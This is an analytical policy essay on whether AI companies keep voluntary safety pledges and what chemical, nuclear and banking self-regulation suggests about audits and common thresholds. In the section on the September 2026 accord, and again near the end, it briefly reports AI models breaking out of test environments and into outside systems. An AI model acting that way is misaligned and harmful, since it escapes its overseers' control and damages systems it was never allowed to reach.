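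Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

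The average score was 53 percent, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had also had the least time. The results for single indicators tell us more about thresholds than the totals do:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it |
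|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| It has outsiders red-team its models | 8 of 16 |
| It red-teams its models internally | 7 of 16 |
| It reports its safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
| Its red-teaming covers all the risks named in the pledge | 2 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information about risks with a government | 2 of 16 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps sell the models, but fewer than a third published the safety tests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met either of the last two indicators.

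The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Their average was 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' abstract but 23 percent in the results section. The difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, which gets no points in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated content, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

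A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company might protect its weights very well and have good reasons to say little about it. But nobody had the job of checking in private either. The pledges also had no agreed interpreter, so each company could decide what it had promised and whether it had done it. Some companies gave themselves credit that Wang and colleagues did not. Meta, for example, counted its public documents as sharing information with companies and governments, although the researchers thought this commitment required more than public disclosure.

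### Private thresholds by a common deadline

The Seoul pledge committed companies to setting thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. They include most of the large American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

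Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company had chosen them, and give examples. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

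Each company wrote its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and assessed its own models against them. Common thresholds would have made the agreement strong. The pledge requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their work. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The companies therefore had a deadline for setting their own thresholds before any common ones existed.

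The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded the signatories when the deadline passed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, summarises the same assessment in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), reporting that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Even the six that had published everything required got modest grades, partly because The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague.

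The twelve frameworks that METR surveyed had all appeared by March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft. Two came from Magic and Nvidia, which signed after Seoul, and the rest came from ten of the 16 original signatories. Eight of those ten frameworks contained capability thresholds, though the pledge also allowed other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents, names Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as original signatories without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

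The signatories also promised much less in these documents than they could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers acknowledge that such scores may be natural in a young industry. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so the signatories could have agreed on a much higher common standard without inventing anything new.

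### Grades for nine companies

A company can fail to follow even a well-written framework, so a broader assessment is also useful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes one about twice a year. For the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey.

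| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D |
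| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F |

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions did worse the second time, and only Meta did better. On existential safety, which covers the control of highly advanced AI, the best grade among all nine companies was a D+. More than two years after Seoul, the reviewers were still telling Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full safety framework.

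These grades are expert opinion rather than measurement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Only five companies completed the survey, and some of the low marks given to Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral may reflect their failure to complete it. Mistral also objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a framework after promising one.

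According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some of them made pausing conditional on what competitors do. All four had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

Whether they broke that promise is arguable. The AGORA text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic explained its February 2026 change at length. A company could also say that it had changed its thresholds, which the pledge let it set, and would still stop if a model crossed the new ones. But if each signatory can revise the promise by explaining itself, its rivals have little assurance. They may have signed expecting everyone to stop in the same circumstances,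 and the text names nobody who could tell them whether that is still true.

### Whether signing changed anything

The best evidence that a joint pledge changed what companies did is the timing of the safety frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline, there were twelve, and the total was the same nine months later. If companies had only been following a trend, more would probably have published during the rest of 2025. California's law requiring frameworks came too late to explain the increase, although companies already knew that European rules were coming. The Seoul deadline probably led several companies to write down thresholds that they would otherwise have written later or not at all, but the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI were already public in 2023.

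Publishing a framework is a fairly easy way to keep a promise, however, and there is less evidence that signing made companies more careful. In the index, the seven companies that signed in Seoul average 1.45 on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1, and the two that didn't sign average 0.67. But this difference comes from four of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The other three average 0.62, slightly less than the non-signatories. Alibaba, which never signed, scores higher than the signatories xAI and Mistral.

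Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the non-signatories are not a clean comparison group. METR lists an article from Carnegie, a think tank, about Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, that have made promises mirroring those made in Seoul. If so, the comparison is partly between two groups that made similar promises to different audiences.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap among the companies that made the 2023 commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but careful companies may also have been more likely to join. The commitments may also have fitted its members better, since some of the other signatories largely don't develop their own models. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September,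 at 69 percent against 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to what the pledge required.

To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before the pledge and scores for similar companies that never signed. For example, if signatories had risen from 35 to 53 percent while the others rose from 25 to 38 over the same period, 13 of the signatories' 18 points might have come without the pledge, leaving about 5 that could be credited to it. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their study can show how far companies had publicly met the commitments but not whether the commitments made any difference.

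Three other influences make it harder to tell how much the joint promises changed what companies did. Companies copy each other, so a framework may spread because investors and new recruits expect one. Laws now refer to the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. A company that has just had an embarrassing incident may also tighten its controls, whether or not it has signed anything.

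Still, none of these easily explains which promises the companies kept. Signatories described their models' abilities, joined forums and published frameworks. They disclosed much less about safety tests, and several leading companies retreated from the promise to stop, which could have hurt them most. In the German chip game, students who faced an uncertain threshold behaved similarly, often buying the cheap chips but seldom the expensive ones.

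### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It followed disclosures that several companies' models had broken out of test environments or into outside systems. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
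2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord corrects one of the main faults of the earlier pledges by giving outsiders a formal role in checking. It also sets target dates, which the signatories discussed with the administration on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees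 to meet by then to review compliance.

The accord calls for companies to monitor dangerous capabilities but sets no common threshold at which they must act, so it is weaker in this respect than the Seoul pledge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also establishes no common auditor or single method of testing.

An audit under the accord would check whether a company's controls work, but not whether the company has set its danger threshold at a sensible level. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes wording under which the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose one company treats its model as dangerous when it succeeds in 10 percent of simulated attacks, and another only at 60 percent. If both companies' controls work at those thresholds, both can pass, although the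 second would ignore a model that the first considered dangerous.

Each company also hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. An auditor that reports to an independent board committee may be under less pressure than one that reports to the managers whose model it is checking. But unless the companies publish the results, rivals won't know whether the others are complying, so they can't respond to a breach.

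Nobody has promised to respond to one in any case. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this with the president's June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine frontier models before their release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law later. A federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

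The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and these meetings could still produce a common threshold. All six companies already have frameworks to start from, though Nvidia's has no capability thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier pledges, are not among the six, nor is any company from outside the United States. The January deadline will give an early indication of how much the group is willing to commit to. Adopting the same minimum standards would limit the companies' discretion in a way that neither earlier pledge did. If each company writes its own standards instead, the only change from the arrangement made in Seoul will be the addition of auditors.

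OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also looking for agreement in a smaller group. They held safety talks in autumn 2026, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a standards body. Three companies can agree on a test more easily than twenty, but these three already have the best grades in the index, so an agreement among them would leave out the developers with the weakest practices. It could also raise antitrust concerns. A standards body would add most if it could set one threshold for all its members and test their models itself, including unreleased ones.

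## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and banking

The AI companies' joint pledges are too recent for their long-term effects to be known. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and banks have partly regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The chemical companies adopted a common code that set no common limits, the nuclear operators inspected and graded each other, and the banks put their own estimates of risk into a common formula.

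### A common code in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

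Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the first decade.

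King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that the US government had required from all but the smallest plants since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. By then 160 of the companies, mostly large ones, were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and products.

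Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then fell further behind by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. In another analysis, which included the years before the programme, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 onwards than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. When King and Lenox analysed individual plants instead of whole companies, members' speedup was still 7 to 9 points smaller than non-members'. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while doing worse than its competitors.

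Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have been more eager to join, so these comparisons don't prove that membership slowed their progress. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test depended largely on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

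*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem by using plants whose membership had little to do with their own pollution. For example, if a company joins because local regulators are putting pressure on its New Jersey plant, its Louisiana plant also becomes part of the programme, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The study used such differences to compare 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant reduced its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset three to four years of average reductions.

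The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the work, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured pollution per employee. They found no average effect in most analyses and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in several. Membership did not reduce the average plant's pollution in either version.

### How membership could make a company worse

King and Lenox argue that a company might pollute more after promising to pollute less because membership works like insurance. A company with a poor record faces pressure from campaigners, regulators and courts. Once it joins, it can say that it follows the industry's accepted practice, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent. With less pressure, it has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

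A common code can also make companies harder to tell apart. Without one, each company would respond to public concern in its own way, and the differences would help outsiders identify the careless ones. If clean and dirty companies all display the same logo, the clean ones gain less from being clean. Campaigners may then focus on companies outside the programme, which would help explain why non-members improved faster.

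King and Lenox add that the chemical companies were trying to protect their shared reputation, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they depend on. A trade association can improve an industry's reputation by changing what people believe about its pollution, which may be cheaper than polluting less. AI developers have a similar choice, because a published safety framework can reassure customers and legislators whether or not the company tests its models well.

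Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants.

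The difference probably arises because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas lawful emissions cost the company little. If so, a voluntary code works best against harms that the company would pay for anyway. Such a code would then be more promising against the theft of an AI company's model weights than against a stranger's misuse of its model.

### What outside certification changed

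In 2002 the association announced that it would replace the old codes and require independent certification. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry cited these changes in response to Lenox's findings. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Two studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.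 Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The auditors' task probably explains much of this. According to an early draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. They don't check whether its emissions are below any particular level, so a heavily polluting company can pass if its paperwork and procedures are in order. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured pollution against a legal limit. The White House accord is closer to Responsible Care because its auditors will check controls rather than thresholds.

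Certification also had less to add because by 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of what Responsible Care members were asked to do, up from 13 percent in 1988. The draft also cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants reduced their emissions more than others did. Certification of management systems can therefore be useful, though it had little detectable effect in Responsible Care, the programme most like the AI companies' pledges.

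### Nuclear operators that graded each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Utilities can generate electricity in other ways, so the owners of nuclear plants feared that another accident anywhere could close every plant. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants.

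The US Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to see whether oil companies could copy them. At that time INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who understood a plant as well as its managers did.

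The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, between 40 and 50 percent got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or 4. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and showed them every site's grade. One chief executive told Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, that seeing the rankings "hits you right between the eyeballs". A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain the problem at the meeting.

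Only the chief executives saw all the grades. INPO had at first sent its full reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but its inspectors responded by writing more tactfully. According to Taylor and Wolak, INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its later chief executive James Ellis thought this made discussions more candid. An external evaluator of AI models could likewise share grades among the companies' chief executives but send the details of each evaluation only to the model's developer.

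A bad grade also cost money. Nuclear plants buy some of their insurance from a company they own jointly, which could view INPO's grades and charged lower premiums to sites that did well. The insurer expected every customer to belong to INPO or to show that it had equally good oversight by other means, and no utility had ever tried to do without INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, could order a plant to close. INPO met it four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The regulator's power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO scheduled more inspections, sent stern letters and met the company's leaders, but the problems continued. The regulator then ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by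 INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

The case made INPO's reputation, but INPO had pressed the company for years before the shutdown, and its grades and letters had not been enough. An AI inspectorate whose only penalty is embarrassment might do no better against a determined company, and it would have far less time before the next model came out.

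### How much of the improvement was INPO's work

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and emergency shutdowns became rarer. In the early 1970s the plants produced less than half of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly at full power. By 2010 they produced about 91 percent. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, cited by Taylor and Wolak, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell significantly after the accident, and that it fell most at the plants where it had been highest.

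In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits self-regulation with much of the change. The worst plants made large gains, as one would expect if INPO's pressure on poor performers worked. But the evidence is weaker than for chemicals, because all the utilities joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

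Other changes contributed later. Mergers put more plants under experienced operators, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012. Some states began to reward utilities for keeping their reactors running. From the late 1990s, as electricity markets opened to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after these sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of such research and found much smaller and less significant effects. The sales also came too late to explain the improvements of the 1980s. INPO probably helped, but only as part of a system that included a powerful regulator.

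This system could still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force blamed the owner, the regulator and the industry for failing to follow up on earlier experience with such leaks. The failure fell partly within one of INPO's main tasks, sharing the lessons of past incidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

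### Banks that calculated their own risk

Banking is the closest parallel to an AI company judging its own model. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital, and capital is expensive. Under Basel I, the first international rules, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and gave each category a fixed risk weight, so a loan to a very safe company could require as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. Basel II, the next version, let banks with approved models estimate the risk of each loan themselves and put the results into a common formula.

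The formula gives a bank a reason to be optimistic. Suppose it lends €100 million to a large company for two and a half years and expects to lose 45 percent of the money if the company defaults. The capital it needs then depends on its estimate of the chance of default within a year:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |
| 1.0% | €7.4 million |
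| 0.5% | €5.6 million |

If the true chance of default is 1.5 percent, a bank that reports 0.5 percent can hold about a third less capital than it should, which lets it lend more. Outsiders can't easily challenge the estimate, because nobody can observe a probability directly and a single default is little evidence that the estimate was wrong.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied what German banks did with this freedom. The banks adopted the new system in stages, so loans under the old and new rules existed side by side. An earlier version of the paper reports that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than loans under the old one but defaulted more often.

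Bad luck could explain part of this gap, because an honest estimate will be too low if the economy does worse than expected. But it doesn't explain why the banks that gained most from low estimates underreported the most. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they made under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks that shared a large loan to the same borrower. The borrower's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it, so the estimates should be similar. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low figure, reported lower risk. The pattern remained when they allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it wasn't merely due to some banks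 always being more optimistic. It was strongest for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. The estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans, so they contained less information about risk.

Investment banks in the United States had even more freedom. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, started a voluntary programme that let the largest ones assess their own risks. The Oil Spill Commission recounts that the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns failed to anticipate how a sharp fall in house prices would affect them.

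These banks shared a definition of the hazard and, under Basel II, a rule for what must follow, both of which most AI companies lack. The rule still produced biased results because each bank supplied its own numbers. A shared AI threshold would have the same weakness if each company ran its own tests. If AI companies behave like the banks in the research on shared loans, understatement will be most common at companies that can least afford the safeguards, and with dangers that outsiders find hard to assess.

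### A floor under the banks' estimates

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking rules, agreed on a common minimum for banks that use their own models. Each of these banks calculates its total risk-weighted lending twice, once with its models and once with a standard formula that leaves it much less discretion. The total it uses must be at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure. The rule allows a long transition, and the European Union began to phase it in during 2025.

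Suppose the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion in risk-weighted assets. If the bank's own models give €60 billion, the floor raises this to €72.5 billion. If they give €80 billion, the floor has no effect, even if an honest estimate would have been €95 billion. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from understating its risk, but doesn't make the bank estimate that risk honestly. It also weakens the bank's reason to prefer safe loans, because a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify €50 billion must still hold capital for €72.5 billion.

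Years before the floor, Behn and colleagues argued in a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity. The floor follows that argument only in part, because it keeps the banks' models and adds a simpler calculation to check them.

AI could have a similar floor. If a model scored above an agreed level on a common test, its developer would have to apply at least a fixed set of safeguards, even if its own assessment was reassuring. The developer could still choose to do more. Some models that were harmless in practice would get safeguards they didn't need, which companies would have to accept in exchange for fewer disputes. The floor would work only if companies couldn't influence the common test as easily as their own. The standard formula for banks relies mostly on facts a supervisor can check,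 such as the type of borrower. An AI test would need comparable protection against weak elicitation, meaning testing that fails to bring out a model's full capabilities.

### How far the parallels hold for AI

| Industry | Common measure | Outside check | Penalty | Shared fate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals before 2005 | No common target | None required | Expulsion, which the association never used | One disaster harmed every company's reputation | Members polluted no less than non-members and perhaps more, but had fewer accidents |
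| Chemicals from 2005 | Management systems, not emissions | Accredited auditors | Loss of the certificate and membership | As before | No detectable further benefit |
| Nuclear power | Grades from 1 to 5 | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities, plus the regulator | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a possible shutdown | Very strong | Large improvement, partly for other reasons |
| Banks using their own models | A common formula with each bank's own estimates | Supervisors who approve the models | More capital for banks that report more risk | Weak, since governments rescue large banks | Banks underreported risk |

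The nuclear industry had the strongest arrangements in every column and probably the best result. But three industries are too few to tell which arrangement mattered most, and frontier AI developers differ from all three.

The AI industry differs from nuclear power mainly in how much companies compete. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own areas at prices set by regulators. They lost little by lending an engineer to a struggling utility, and they couldn't earn much extra by taking risks. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a few months' lead can be very valuable. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspection every two years was useful, whereas an AI company may release several models in that time.

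The Oil Spill Commission saw similar obstacles to an oil industry version of INPO. Drilling companies use varied and changing technology, work in many places and keep their methods secret from each other. The commission still recommended a safety institute, on the condition that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry. AI developers resemble oil companies more than nuclear utilities in these respects, and an AI inspectorate would have the same reason to be separate from the industry's lobbyists.

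It is unclear how much AI companies share a common fate. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear operators policed each other because the country could manage without nuclear power, while banks expected protection because the economy depends on them. A catastrophe caused by one AI model might lead governments to restrict all developers. But the more businesses and governments rely on AI, the more its developers will resemble banks. After the AI break-ins of 2026, the White House responded with a voluntary accord rather than a shutdown.

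Understated risks would also be harder to detect in AI than in banking or chemicals. Banks make thousands of loans, and within a few years the defaults show whether they underestimated the risk. Chemical plants had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an AI company could underestimate a danger for years without any event to prove it wrong.

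AI evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors, because several teams can independently test the same model many times. They could deliberately set up a comparison like Plosser and Santos's study of shared loans by giving the same model to its developer, a rival and an external evaluator, and checking who tends to report the least danger.

Frontier AI developers are also few. Responsible Care had to influence more than a hundred chemical companies, many of them unknown to the public, while INPO could gather every nuclear utility's chief executive in one room. The leading AI developers would make an even smaller group, so each would notice if another was absent.

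## Laws, auditors, antitrust and firms outside an agreement

The nuclear industry's inspectors worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers now face several laws, but none of the four main ones sets a common capability threshold. Under each, a company writes its own thresholds and must then follow them.

### Laws that hold companies to their own thresholds

| Law | Takes effect | Who sets the capability thresholds | Independent check |
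|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Each company | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Each company | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Each company | A yearly audit from 2028 |
| European Union, code of practice under the AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Each company, for four named risks | External evaluation, with exceptions |

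The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must state the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law therefore provides a common definition of severe harm, which the companies' own documents lack, but lets each company decide which abilities would make such harm likely.

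A company can also change its thresholds, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Until then, it must follow the old ones. A company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and The Midas Project relied on this rule in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Even the smallest company covered by the framework requirement earns $1 million in less than a day, so the fine alone would seldom outweigh the profit from an early release.

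An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions besides the frameworks: reports on serious safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The whistleblower rules may matter most when a company hides that it has crossed a threshold, because an employee who can safely report it makes outsiders more likely to find out.

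New York's law closely resembles California's. Both cover large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adds yearly independent audits, which no other state had required, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, they will have no reason to object to a threshold that is too high.

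The European code goes furthest towards a common standard. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Signatories can't leave any of these out, whereas a company with a voluntary framework can. But they still define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act behind the code binds every provider of the most capable models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue (about 11 days' worth), whichever is higher.

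Enforcing private promises gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their thresholds vaguely, since a breach of a vague threshold is harder to prove. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and infers that a developer will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real" if it needs to. If the law itself set the threshold, companies couldn't reduce their legal exposure by drafting loosely.

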